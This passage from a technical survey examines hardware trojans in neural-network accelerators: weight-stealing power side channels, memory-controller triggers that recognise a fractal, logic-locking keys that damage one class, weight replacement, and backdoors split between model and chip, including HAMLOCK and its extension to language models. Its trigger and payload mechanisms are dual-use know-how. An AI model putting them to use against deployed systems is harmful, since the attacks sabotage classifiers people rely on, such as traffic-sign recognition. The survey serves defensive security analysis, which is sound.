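| Critical if always firing | 1,598 (89%) | 22,877 (91%) | 404 (100%) |
| Largest loss from one hidden neuron | 89.29 points | 77.27 points | 71.42 points |

The researchers' reason for choosing constant firing as the payload is clearest in the gesture network, where only a tenth of the neurons are critical if silenced but nine tenths are critical if they fire constantly. In the worst cases, accuracy in all three networks fell to about 5 to 9%, roughly the level of random guessing.

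The damage in these worst cases depends on which layer the neuron is in. In the handwritten-digit network, attacking the most harmful neuron in any of the first three layers lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, while attacking one in the fourth layer lowered it by 89. A foundry employee who infected a neuron but had no influence on the compiler might therefore do little harm. An output-layer neuron that always fires makes the network choose that neuron's class every time. But the output layer has so few neurons that a defender could inspect them all, so the researchers recommend hiding the trojan in an earlier layer.

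Raptis and colleagues also built the digital version on an FPGA, in an accelerator that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Activating the trojan reduced accuracy from 85% to 25%, because the network answered "hearts" every time. The trojan increased the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic elements, from 44,704 to 44,766, or 0.138%. The number of flip-flops, which store single bits, fell by eight because the design software optimised the infected version differently. This may also have slightly affected the number of lookup tables.

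Power consumption rose from 3.516 to 3.517 watts, or 0.028%. Because these figures are rounded, the true increase could be anything from almost zero to 2 milliwatts, which would be very hard to notice. The trojan stays the same size when the network grows, so it would take up an even smaller share of a larger chip.

Sorrentino and colleagues' survey lists two representative hardware trojans, and this is the only one that its designers tested on hardware, but the accelerator did not use eNVM. The version for analogue neurons would suit a crossbar better, but it exists only as a transistor-level simulation in which the trojan keeps the neuron's capacitor charging.

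### An earlier design that flips weights

*NeuroAttack* (Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) also uses one neuron to detect the attacker's input, but its payload flips chosen bits of the weights. The trojan activates when the neuron's output exceeds a threshold. In a spiking network, a counter adds up the neuron's spikes and resets after each input. The network therefore fails only on images that carry the attacker's mark, whereas the trojan of Raptis and colleagues, once triggered, affects every later input.

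The attacker knows the weights and selects the bits whose flips increase the network's error the most. About 30 flips ruined two networks that recognise handwritten digits. Four flips reduced the accuracy of a network that classifies small colour photographs from 79% to about 10%.

Venceslai and colleagues found a suitable mark by adjusting pixels until the chosen neuron responded far more strongly than usual. They then compared how many of 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 marked ones would activate the trojan.

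| Network and location of the neuron | Ordinary images | Marked images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first convolutional layer | 0 | 10,000 |
| Digits, second convolutional layer | 5 | 7,585 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 15 | 9,904 |
| Photographs, first convolutional layer | 4 | 10,000 |

The trojan works best in the first layer, where a neuron responds to a small area of the image and the attacker can control its output with a few pixels. In the fully connected network, the mark is almost invisible noise spread over the whole image, which is harder to apply than a small patch. Fifteen accidental activations in 10,000 images would cause at most 15 extra errors, since the trojan switches off after each image.

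Venceslai and colleagues estimated that the payload needs 18 transistors for each flipped bit, or 540 for the digit networks and 72 for the photograph network. These counts exclude the comparator and the spike counter. They did not build the circuit. They used spiking networks converted from conventional ones and applied the conventional networks' trigger results to them, reasoning that a neuron's spike rate is proportional to its original output.

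The payload would suit a chip that reads its weights from eNVM as bits and multiplies them in digital logic, but not a computing crossbar, where the weights never leave the array as bits.

### Isolating a single weight

Wu and colleagues silence neurons for a different purpose, to steal the weights. In their simulated accelerator, each column of a crossbar feeds an integrate-and-fire converter, which spikes faster when the current is larger. Each spike draws a little power, so the chip's power consumption contains information about the weights. This information is normally hard to use because many converters run at once and each receives the combined current of many cells.

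The trojan gives every converter a payload that can divert the column's current away from it. The attacker first sends an image with pixel patterns that switch off all the converters except one. The next image has a single active pixel, so only one row receives a voltage. The remaining converter now receives the current of one cell, and its spikes are visible in the chip's power consumption. The attacker repeats the measurement with other pixels to read the rest of the column. Sending the first image again restores the converters, and a different code selects the next column.

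To turn a power trace into a weight, the attacker splits it into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform, then looks for the closest match in a library of traces prepared from known currents. In the earlier integrate-and-fire example, a 10-microsiemens cell at 0.2 volts would produce 4 million spikes a second, and a 9-microsiemens cell would produce 3.6 million. The attacker has to detect this 0.4-megahertz difference to tell the cells apart.

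Wu and colleagues give the resolution of their analysis as about 250 kilohertz, which would be enough in this example, but that figure is inconsistent with their other numbers. They sampled the power every 100 picoseconds, or 10 billion times a second, and used 4,096 frequency bins. This gives a resolution of about 2.4 megahertz (10 gigahertz divided by 4,096), ten times coarser than stated. The coarser resolution could still be sufficient, because their converter may spike much faster than the one in the example.

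The victim was a network with 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has

400 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 41,000

weights. The researchers trained it on 60,000 black-and-white images of digits until it reached about 93% accuracy. They calculated the cells' currents with NeuroSim, a simulator that includes variation between cells and between writes. They then simulated the converters transistor by transistor in a 65-nanometre process. These simulations covered variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature, as well as noise like that from a neighbouring processor.

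### How many weights the attacker recovers

The simulations covered four types of memory: a tantalum- and hafnium-oxide RRAM, a phase-change memory, EpiRAM (a resistive memory in which silver moves through silicon-germanium) and a ferroelectric transistor, whose ferroelectric layer changes how well it conducts. Unlike the ferroelectric capacitor memory described earlier, the transistor has a steady conductance, so it can multiply in a crossbar. The simulations also varied the converters from 8 to 256 steps.

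In Wu and colleagues' results, the attack recovers more than 90% of the weights from ferroelectric transistors only if the converter has enough resolution. Adding two bits of resolution raised recovery from 64.1 to 97.1% for these transistors, but only from 94.4 to 97.8% for EpiRAM. At the lower resolution, the attacker would miss about 14,700 of the 41,000 weights stored in ferroelectric transistors. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the attack recovers more than 90% whatever the memory type. The survey by Sorrentino and colleagues repeats the 90% figure without the condition on resolution.

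Recovered weights may also be inexact. The attack misses cells whose current is too small to make the converter spike, and the attacker assigns them the lowest conductance. For the other cells, the converter's rounding can make the estimated weight slightly wrong. These errors help explain why a higher recovery rate did not always produce a more accurate copy of the network.

The first layer contains 40,000 of the 41,000 weights, or 97.6%. An attacker could therefore steal more than 90% of the weights without reading any from the second layer. Wu and colleagues do not report separate rates for the two layers.

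The copied network's accuracy is a more useful measure because the thief wants a working copy. With a 32-step converter, the copy's accuracy differed from the original's by less than 2.65 percentage points for all four memory types. That is close enough for the copies to be useful, at least for a network this small. Some copies were more accurate than the original. The researchers suspect that training had left the original in a local minimum, a solution that small adjustments cannot improve. Chance could also explain a small advantage, and the researchers do not report repeated runs that would rule it out.

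### Accidental activation and size

The trigger responds to a chosen combination of pixels. An image of 400 black-or-white pixels has 2^400 possible patterns, more than enough to give each converter its own code. A longer code makes an accidental match less likely but requires a larger circuit.

According to Wu and colleagues, a code of 50 to 75 bits leads to one accidental activation in 1,000 random inputs. That rate is far too high if the inputs are truly random. If every pixel is equally likely to be black or white, a 50-bit code matches once in 2^50 inputs, or about once in a million billion. A 10-bit code would match about once in 1,000. A code of 50 to 75 bits would match that often only if each pixel agreed with it about 87 to 91% of the time, which could happen if both the test images and the codes were mostly background.

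Wu and colleagues' conference slides and poster both give a rate far below one in 10,000 input sequences. Neither explains why this differs from the paper.

The exact rate matters because each match toggles the trojan. If an ordinary image switches a converter off, the converter stays off until the same code appears again. At 30 images a second, one accidental activation in 1,000 images would mean 108 an hour, in a network with only 110 neurons. The owner would soon notice the falling accuracy. An attacker could avoid this by choosing pixel combinations that real images never contain, but would need to know what kind of images the customer will use.

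The paper and the slides also differ on the trojan's size. In the paper, Wu and colleagues limit it to 0.5% of the chip's area, assuming that a smaller trojan would escape tests designed to activate it. Their slides give a range of 0.28 to 0.87%, depending on the length of the code, so trojans with the longest codes would exceed the limit.

The researchers also compared the power consumption of infected and clean chips over 400 read cycles with the trojan inactive. The signal-to-noise ratio differed by less than 1.75 decibels, and they describe the two power spectra as similar. But 1.75 decibels is a factor of about 1.5, which a careful comparison with a clean chip might detect, though most buyers would not have a clean chip.

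### What power measurements reveal without a trojan

*Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) describes how an attacker can reconstruct a network's structure using only the power traces of a chip that computes in memory. One method uses the total time that each tile (a block of crossbars with its own converters) is active. The traces were simulated at various sampling rates and noise levels. Sorrentino and colleagues note that the attack recovered the layers of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, without access to its stored weights.

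Such an attack could reveal the number and size of the layers, which Wu and colleagues assume their attacker already knows. It would not replace the trojan, because the power consumption of a normally working chip mixes the contributions of thousands of cells.

There is some physical evidence for the underlying leak. Sorrentino and colleagues cite experiments by Goswami and colleagues on spiking networks in an FPGA, in which power consumption revealed how many neurons were firing and gave clues about whether weights were positive or negative. They also list a study that used both a prototype and simulation to examine leakage from the converters of a magnetic in-memory computer. Neither the FPGA experiments nor the prototype study isolated a single cell.

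Perez and Pagliarini tested the encryption trojan on 25 real chips, and it leaked secret data through the supply current. Its designers could make the signal as strong as they needed, whereas the spikes of one converter are a by-product of normal operation. Wu and colleagues read these spikes from a simulated power rail inside the chip. An attacker with an oscilloscope would have to measure from outside the chip, where the capacitors that stabilise the supply smooth out fast fluctuations.

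### Larger networks

Wu and colleagues limited their study to accelerators with few adjustable settings and left more complex models to future work. TetraMem's planned MLX300 chip is to hold up to 64 million weights, about 1,600 times as many as the example in their study.

The attacker may find it harder to detect a single cell's current than to take the many measurements needed. At one millisecond per weight, reading 41,000 weights would take 41 seconds, and reading 64 million would take about 18 hours. But the converter is designed to measure the combined current of many cells. If a 32-step converter has to cover the current of all 400 cells in a column at their highest conductance, each step equals the current of 12.5 cells, and a single cell does not register. The high recovery rates therefore imply converters with a much narrower range. Such a range is realistic because the inputs to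 a column are rarely all active at once, but the attack's success depends on how far the designers narrowed it.

An accelerator can be made larger without lengthening its columns. *PowerGAN* (2023) describes a design that spreads each layer over several tiles and adds up their outputs. A cell's share of its column current then depends on the size of the tile, not the size of the network. But the cells in this design have 16 conductance levels. If a converter has 256 steps and covers 128 cells, each cell spans only two steps, too few to distinguish 16 levels. The attacker would obtain a rough version of each weight, which might still be a useful starting point for training a copy.

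Every converter in every tile would also need its own payload. The payloads' total area would grow with the chip, so their share of it would stay roughly constant, whereas the share taken by the single infected neuron of Raptis and colleagues would shrink. Triggers are a greater difficulty. In the small network, they can read the image directly from the crossbar's inputs, but deeper layers receive the outputs of earlier neurons. The attacker would therefore have to run extra wires from the first layer or find images that produce the right code deeper in the network.

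The attacker also has to activate a single row in a deeper layer, which a one-pixel image does not do on its own. The attacker could leave only one neuron working in each earlier layer, so that only one row of the next crossbar receives a signal. This would work if silenced neurons output zero and the chosen neuron responds to an input the attacker can supply. Some neurons might never respond to one pixel, and the attacker would then need a different image for each of them. Wu and colleagues do not describe how their attack handles this step, even for the 1,000 weights in their second layer.

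## Trojans in digital accelerators that respond to a chosen input

The weight-stealing trojan in a crossbar reads black-and-white pixels directly from the rows, so it doesn't have to search for the image. In a conventional digital accelerator, the pixels are a tiny part of a long stream of weights and activations, and software has often cropped and resized the picture before it reaches the chip. A trojan that reacts to one picture has to find these pixels and recognise them. The accelerator itself needs millions of multiplications to recognise anything, and a trojan that did the same work would be far too large to hide.

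Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed getting around this problem by placing the trojan in the arithmetic circuits, the memory controller, the logic that checks a secret key, or the circuit that loads the weights.

### Why a small circuit struggles to recognise a picture

In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) simulated the memory traffic of several image-recognition networks. The input image made up less than 1% of the data that the accelerator read, and less than 0.2% for VGG, which has an unusually large number of weights. A trojan that checked all this traffic would waste energy and have many more chances to fire by accident.

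The picture also changes before it reaches the chip, because the camera adds noise and software may rotate, crop or resize it. A typical DRAM request carries 64 bytes, which Hu and colleagues treat as a tile of 8 × 8 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image arrives from memory as 784 separate tiles. In an earlier proposal, the trojan checks a few marked pixels at fixed positions. This takes very little hardware, but cropping a single row from the top of the image would move every mark.

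### Targeted and untargeted misclassification

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong answer the attacker chose.

The payload needs more control for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 8 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", and picks the highest. Lowering the "cat" score by 3 makes the network answer "dog", which is enough for an untargeted attack. To get "ship", the attacker has to raise its score by more than 7 or push both of the other scores below it. Random errors often change the network's answer, but rarely to the one the attacker wants.

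Both terms describe only the output. Attacks also differ in which inputs they affect: one particular image, any image with a certain mark, or every image of a class.

### Changing a few neurons

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) was among the first papers to propose a trojan in a neural network's circuits. The attacker in the paper knows the network's structure and all its weights but has no training or test data. A foundry would have this knowledge if the designer had hard-wired the weights into the chip to save time and energy.

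The attacker picks an input and calculates the values that reach a chosen layer when the network processes it. A trigger circuit at that layer detects these values. The attacker then works out how strongly each neuron in the layer affects the score of each class, changes the output of the most useful neuron, and recalculates the network's answer. They repeat this until the answer is wrong in the desired way, skipping any neuron already at its maximum output. The payload can be a switch that replaces the outputs of the selected neurons, or a modified multiplier that gives a wrong product when the trigger values arrive.

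Clements and Lao tested the method on a seven-layer network that recognised over 99% of handwritten digits. In their detailed results, the targeted attack, which gives a selected input a specified label, needed to change 0.39% of the fifth layer's 5,880 neurons, or about 23, and succeeded 99% of the time. The untargeted attack needed 0.03%, or about two neurons. Their abstract instead gives the 0.03% figure for the targeted attack.

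These figures are for trigger images that look like ordinary digits. With random images, the targeted attack needed only about five neurons in the same layer. It needed about 89 when the activation function limited every output to between −1 and 1, because each neuron could contribute less. In the output layer, changing one neuron was enough for an untargeted attack, and a targeted attack with an ordinary-looking digit needed about two.

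The infected network gave the same answers to the test images as the original. But Clements and Lao did not design a complete circuit, so they have no figures for area or power. The number of altered neurons is a poor guide to the circuit's size because the trigger may be larger than the payload. Each neuron in the fifth layer receives 720 values (3 × 3 positions in 80 channels), and the trigger has to check enough of them to tell one image from all others. A trigger that required exact values would miss a new photograph of the same digit, because its values would differ slightly. Clements and Lao suggest accepting values close to the expected ones, but did not measure how much difference a trigger could allow.

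The attack best suits a hard-wired network in which each neuron has its own circuit. Most accelerators reuse the same arithmetic units for many neurons, so the trojan would also have to track which neuron a unit is computing.

### Finding the image from memory traffic

*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model but supplies the memory controller, a block that many companies buy from outside suppliers. All data between the accelerator and its DRAM passes through this block.

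The trojan first has to locate the image. The accelerator normally fetches a new image after the last layer, so the trojan has to detect when that layer ends. It detects the boundaries between layers from bursts of writes, since accelerators tend to write out their results near the end of each layer. It identifies the last layer by its high ratio of reads to writes. That layer is usually fully connected, meaning every input has a separate weight for every output, so the accelerator reads many weights and writes few results.

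For example, suppose the last layer has 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and each number crosses the memory bus once. The accelerator reads about 4.1 million numbers and writes 1,000. It then starts on the next image by reading about 152,000 pixel values and weights, and its first convolutional layer writes 3.2 million activations. The ratios are

4,100,000 / 1,000 = 4,100 and 152,000 / 3,200,000 ≈ 0.05

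so the ratio falls by a factor of more than 80,000 when a new image begins. In the 2020 follow-up, Hu and colleagues made the trojan look for a fall of more than 2,000. Between most other layers in their simulations, the ratio changed by a factor of 2 at most.

### Recognising a fractal

The attacker can choose an image that is easy to recognise. Zhao and colleagues used a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, such as a triangle made of smaller triangles. Its tiles resemble each other even after resizing or cropping.

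The trojan converts each tile to black and white and counts its black pixels. The first tile with roughly the right count becomes the reference. If a later tile has a similar count, the trojan compares it with the reference pixel by pixel and treats it as similar if more than 57 of its 64 pixels match. The trojan activates once it has found enough similar tiles. It never stores the trigger image, and the comparison needs only simple logic gates and adders. Checking the black-pixel count first is important because ordinary pictures also contain many identical tiles, for example in a clear sky.

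Hu and colleagues tested the trigger on altered versions of a 900 × 900 fractal.

| Change to the trigger image | Trigger success |
|---|---|
| Cropping to 800 × 800 | About 100% |
| Cropping to 256 × 256 | About 89% |
| Resizing to 300 × 300, then cropping to 256 × 256 | About 95% |
| Rotation by up to 20 degrees | 100% |
| Rotation by up to 40 degrees | 97.3% |
| Heavy cropping, rotation and blur together | 91% |

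Of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet, 0.02%, or about 256, set off the trigger. At 30 images a second, that would mean an accidental activation about every three minutes. A version with two reference tiles did not fire on any of the photographs. But 1.28 million images make only 12 hours of video at that speed, so the test cannot rule out a few accidental activations a week. The researchers tested the recognition of the fractal separately from the search for the image in memory traffic, so they did not show the complete trigger working in an accelerator.

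### What the memory trojan does to the network

In the untargeted version, the trojan replaces some activations with zeros as the accelerator writes them to memory. Setting 30% of the values in the convolutional layers to zero cut the accuracy of ResNet34, an image-recognition network, by 95%. The weights remain intact, so the network works normally again when the attack ends.

Nobody needs the network to recognise the fractal, so misclassifying it would do little harm. The payload therefore stays on for a fixed period after the trigger and affects the images that follow. The attacker has to show the fractal just before the image they want misclassified.

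Hu and colleagues added a targeted version that changes the image on its way to the accelerator. Storing a complete replacement image would take 0.085 square millimetres, about 9% of the controller's area, so they stored a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, calculated in advance to push image-recognition networks towards one chosen label. The patch alone succeeded less than 2% of the time, so the trojan also blacks out the part of the image around it. Together, these changes produced the chosen label, out of 1,000 possible ones, more than 80% of the time on the four networks used to calculate the patch and more than 60% of the time on four others. The patch needs to work on other networks because the attacker does not know which one the customer will run.

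Zhao and colleagues estimate that the original trojan occupies 0.088% of the memory controller's area. They designed the trojan in a 28-nanometre process but estimated the controller's area for a 22-nanometre one, which overstates the trojan's relative size. If area shrinks with the square of the feature size, the share in a single process would be about 0.054%. The follow-up reports 0.09% for the untargeted version and 0.24% for the targeted one. All these figures come from design software, not from a manufactured chip.

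### A wrong key that damages one class

Logic locking is a defence against foundries that copy a design or secretly make extra chips. The designer adds inputs for a secret key to part of the circuit and never gives the foundry the key. With a wrong key, the circuit makes errors, but many locking schemes restrict these to a very small set of inputs. Frequent errors would let someone with a working chip quickly rule out wrong keys and work towards the correct one.

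Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* that a dishonest foundry could exploit logic locking, which makes a chip work correctly only with the right key. The foundry makes extra chips, loads them with a carefully chosen wrong key and sells them. It does not need to discover the correct key or add any circuitry, so this is a trojan only in a loose sense.

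The wrong key determines which output values of a locked neuron trigger an error. Suppose the neuron's output is usually between 3.1 and 3.3 for images of cars and outside that range for other images. A key that triggers the error at 3.2 will mostly affect images of cars. The locked circuit only has to react to that value because the network has already recognised the car.

The attacker finds such a key by training it like a weight while leaving the real weights unchanged. The attacker needs the locked circuit's design, which a foundry can reconstruct from the layout, and a working chip whose test connections reveal its internal values. Xu and colleagues argue that the attacker can do this without knowing the weights. The search still requires sample images, however, and they ran theirs in software with full access to the networks.

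One neuron was locked in each of three networks. The table shows how the wrong key changed accuracy when the attacker targeted class 1, which is the digit 1 in the first network and cars in the other two.

| Network | Change for class 1 | Average change for other classes | Worst change for another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | −37.4 points | −3.1 points | −22 points |
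| ResNet18, colour photographs | −50.6 points | −2.4 points | −7.5 points |
| ResNeXt29, colour photographs | −69.5 points | −1.7 points | −5 points |

The attack was more precise in the larger networks. In the small network, the key that reduced accuracy on the digit 1 also reduced accuracy on the digit 9 by more than a fifth, presumably because both digits produced similar values in the locked neuron.

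A buyer could notice any of these keys because they have no dormant state, so the chip misclassifies cars from the first day. For ResNeXt29, overall accuracy would fall by about 8.5 points in a test with equal numbers of images from all ten classes, even though the other nine classes lose little accuracy on average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is not very stealthy and suggest looking for keys that affect a rarer feature.

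The attack is also essentially untargeted. The key controls when an error occurs but not how large it is, and attempts to steer the errors towards a chosen class raised the share of images assigned to that class by an average of only 1.15 percentage points.

### Replacing weights as they enter the chip

A trojan can also slightly change the network's weights so that the network itself recognises the trigger. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (*Evil from Within*, 2023) put such a trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA. As the accelerator loads the network, the trojan compares the incoming data with a stored list and replaces 30 weights before the arithmetic units use them. The network then reads a stop sign as "right of way" if the sign carries a mark covering 6.25% of the image.

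The chip's designer does not need to know the model in advance. The trojan does nothing until someone with access to the finished product, for example in a car workshop, extracts the model, calculates the replacement weights and loads them into the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues calculated the weights using 30 of their own photographs of stop signs and none of the original training data.

The main constraint is the trojan's memory, so the backdoor should change as few weights as possible. In one series of tests, enlarging the mark from 2.25% to 6.25% of the image reduced the number of changes one method needed from 80 to 7. Another method needed only two changes, but they were so large that they widened the range of the weights. Converting the network to 8-bit numbers then altered nearly all the other weights in the layer.

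The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. Checking the model file would not detect the trojan because the file never changes. However, the trojan acts only when it detects the original weights, so updating the model would disable it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing only the most significant bits, which would keep the trojan working after small updates but might also make it respond to the wrong data.

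### How the designs compare

| | Arithmetic | Memory controller | Key logic | Weight loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Clements and Lao | Zhao and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Warnecke and colleagues |
| Required knowledge | Structure and all weights | Nothing about the model | Locked circuit and a working chip | The model, but only after deployment |
| Trigger | One chosen image | A fractal | Any image of one class | A mark on an image |
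| Payload | Changes the outputs of a few neurons | Zeroes activations or inserts a patch | Causes errors in one neuron | Replaces 30 weights |
| Success | 99% targeted, 100% untargeted (fifth layer) | Trigger 89 to 100%; targeted payload over 60 or 80% | Class 1 loses 37.4 to 69.5 points | Design goal of 90% |
| Effect on ordinary inputs | None in the test set | 0.02% false triggers, or none with two references | Other classes lose 1.7 to 3.1 points on average | Almost no loss in software tests |
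| Cost | 2 to 23 altered neurons; area unknown | 0.09 or 0.24% of the controller | No added circuitry | 0.24% of the accelerator |
| Evidence | Software | Simulation and design software | Software | FPGA |

The success rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. Making a network misclassify one known digit is much easier than making it misclassify any stop sign with a mark on it. Only the memory-controller trojan detects the trigger picture by itself, which is possible only because the attacker chooses a very unusual picture. The others rely on values that the network has already computed, which saves hardware but requires more knowledge of the model.

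### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on conventional accelerators has mostly improved the trojan's payload and the way it gets into the chip. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) attacks FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA accelerator. An attacker who can modify the compiler can make it add a trojan to the network's last layer, without needing the model or the training data.

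The payload can change the final scores by adding a large number to the score of one class, subtracting from it, or swapping the scores of two classes. This makes a targeted attack simple, whereas Clements and Lao had to search for neurons that would push the answer toward the target class. On a real FPGA, adding to one score made the network assign every image to the same class once the trojan was active. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on colour photographs.

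The trigger, however, counts images regardless of their content. In the experiments, it fired at the fifth image and then either stayed on or fired again at every fifth image. FINN's check missed the trojan because it resets the design before each test input, so the counter never reaches five. A formal proof that the circuit matches the model would not depend on the number of images tested. The trojan increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.71% in the digit accelerator and 2.50% in the larger one. Ahmed and colleagues leave triggers that respond to the input for future work.

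They also describe a 2025 attack by Bhuekar on Gemmini, another system that generates accelerators. Hidden instructions, rather than a chosen picture, activate the trojan, which then changes individual bits of the weights.

Other designs choose more carefully which weights to damage. Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, calculated which weights affect the result most and changed only five to seven of them. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy by 26.7% on average, while reversing their signs reduced it by 48.1%. Reversing the sign of a weight w with input x changes the neuron's sum by 2wx, twice as much as setting the weight to zero.

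The trojan's trigger activates on a rare combination of internal signals, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. If that were the chance in each clock cycle, the trojan would activate about a thousand times a second on a chip running at 100 megahertz, so the figure alone does not show that the trigger is stealthy.

Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, also selected sensitive weights, but their six trojans reduce accuracy gradually, and an owner might mistake the decline for wear or a change in the images. These trojans do not respond to a chosen input either. On an FPGA, they added at most 136 lookup tables and eventually reduced accuracy to as low as 15.2%.

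The main advance in recognizing the chosen input came from changing the model as well as the chip. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) train a few neurons to signal the attacker's mark, so the trojan has to check only a few bits. A 2026 extension applies the idea to language models. The spiking-network trojan that forces one neuron to fire instead relies on an input calculated to make an existing neuron produce the required pattern.

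### Which attacks would work with non-volatile memory

The researchers did not test any of these designs on a chip with eNVM, so the designs' suitability for such a chip has to be inferred from how they work. It depends largely on whether the eNVM only stores the weights or also multiplies with them.

In a microcontroller such as Nordic's nRF54LM20B, a trojan between the RRAM and the digital logic could replace weights as Warnecke and colleagues' trojan did. The memory-controller attack would be harder to transfer, because a trojan in the RRAM's controller would have access to the weights but not to the image, which is in a separate buffer. The trojan would have to be in a part of the chip that handles both.

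In a computing crossbar, the weights never cross a bus during inference, so the trojan cannot replace them in transit. It could still change them once, when the owner programs the array, but the altered weights would remain in the cells, where the owner could find them by reading the array back.

The missing weight traffic also weakens the method for locating the image. In the earlier example, the last layer would read only its 4,096 inputs for every 1,000 results, a ratio of about 4 instead of 4,100. The drop in this ratio at the start of the next image would shrink from a factor of more than 80,000 to about 87, well below the threshold of 2,000. The attacker could lower the threshold, but would have to check that no other layers produce a similar drop. If activations pass straight from one crossbar to the next, the method fails. However, the image then always enters through the same crossbar,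 so a trojan placed there would not have to search for it. The trojan would need a new way of comparing tiles, because the first layer may receive the image in pieces of a different size.

Attacks on individual neurons suit a crossbar's structure well, since a trojan behind the ADC could change the result of a single column. But a foundry cannot hard-code Clements and Lao's trigger values if the customer programs the weights after manufacture. Differences between cells would also make these values vary from chip to chip, so the trigger would need some tolerance. The same differences could move a neuron's output out of the narrow range in which a wrong key causes errors, so the attacker might have to find a new key for each chip.

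A payload that changes the final scores would be the easiest to transfer to an accelerator that computes in non-volatile memory. Once the ADC has converted the last layer's currents, the scores are ordinary digital numbers, so a circuit that adds to one of them does not depend on the type of memory that produced it.

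## Backdoors divided between the model and the chip

A payload that adds to one of a network's final scores is small and works with any kind of memory, but the trojan must also detect the attacker's input, which the network can do much better than a small circuit. In a divided backdoor, the attacker therefore edits the weights slightly so that a chosen mark or word produces a recognisable signal in a few activations. A trojan in the chip detects this signal and changes the result.

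On trusted hardware, the same weights produce the signal, but nothing reacts to it and the model's output is normal. The trojan is only a few comparators, which could not recognise the input without the model's signal. An ordinary backdoor is contained entirely in the model, so testing the model alone might find it.

### A hidden subnetwork

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early backdoor of this kind. The attacker supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares models for it. The full set of weights gives correct answers, but a subset forms a smaller network that gives the attacker's answers. When the trigger fires, the trojan replaces the products of the other weights with zeros before the accelerator adds them up. In one version, five of the nine weights in each 3 × 3 filter remain active.

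Li and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs with a subnetwork that confuses aeroplanes and cars. The complete network classified 91.78% of the images correctly, compared with 91.79% for the original network. With only the subnetwork active, it classified 95.2% of aeroplanes as cars and 90.1% of cars as aeroplanes, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. A similar attack on a face-recognition network swapped the identities of two people every time.

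The attacker has to activate the trojan, for example through a wire connected to one of the chip's pins, but does not have to alter the image. While the trojan is active, it affects every image of an aeroplane or a car.

### HAMLOCK's signal

HAMLOCK reacts to a mark in the image instead. Amgain and colleagues first described it in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

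The simplest version edits one neuron in the first layer so that it responds only to a particular square of 3 × 3 pixels. If the neuron's activation is positive only when the mark is present, the trojan only has to check the sign bit.

For other thresholds, the trojan checks the 8 exponent bits of the activation, which is a 32-bit floating-point number. An activation of 3 is 1.5 × 2^1, and one of 200 is 1.5625 × 2^7. The exponents, 1 and 7, are enough to tell the two apart, so the trojan can ignore the 23 fraction bits.

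A defender who inspected every neuron in the first layer might notice the edited one, so Amgain and colleagues also tested a version with three signalling neurons, one in each of three randomly chosen layers. The trojan activates only if all three exceed their thresholds.

The payload adds a constant to the score of the attacker's class. The researchers set this constant to 1.1 times the highest score they had seen on a few clean images. If that score were 20, the constant would be 22. In the earlier example with scores of 8 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the score for "ship" would rise to 23, far above the other two.

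However, the simplified circuit code in the paper adds a number to the score's exponent, which multiplies the score by a power of two. This would raise a positive score but lower a negative one. The two descriptions are therefore not equivalent, and the success rates fit the first one better.

### Success and clean accuracy on four image datasets

The table combines results for two networks per dataset, except for the handwritten digits, where the researchers used only one. Success is the share of marked images that the network assigned to the attacker's class when it ran on the infected hardware.

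| Images | Accuracy before editing | Largest loss on clean images | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.9–99.1% | 0.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 94.0–98.0% | 1.0 point | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.9% | 1.8 points | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 65.6–71.6% | 2.8 points | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

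Without the trojan, the edited networks assigned at most 0.6% of marked images to the attacker's class. The three-neuron version is less reliable because the mark does not reach neurons in deeper layers directly. Amgain and colleagues needed only a few clean images to prepare it. On one network, five images gave a 70% success rate and 500 gave 98%.

Accuracy on clean images was the same with and without the trojan in every test, so accidental activations must have been rare. But the paper gives most accuracies to a tenth of a percentage point, which is ten images in a test set of 10,000. One accidental activation in 10,000 images could therefore go unnoticed. At 30 images a second, that rate would mean an accidental activation about every five and a half minutes.

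The chip can also combine several signals. In one experiment, the trojan always activated when an image had two marks in different corners, and never when it had only one of them. The researchers also propose a counter that would delay the attack until, for example, a vehicle has covered a certain distance.

### HAMLOCK's area and power

The trojan's size does not depend on the network. Design software estimated its area at 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three in a 45-nanometre process. The share of the chip it takes up depends on the surrounding circuitry.

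| Accelerator | Area, one / three neurons | Power, one / three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Below 0.01% / below 0.01% | Below 0.01% / 0.01% |
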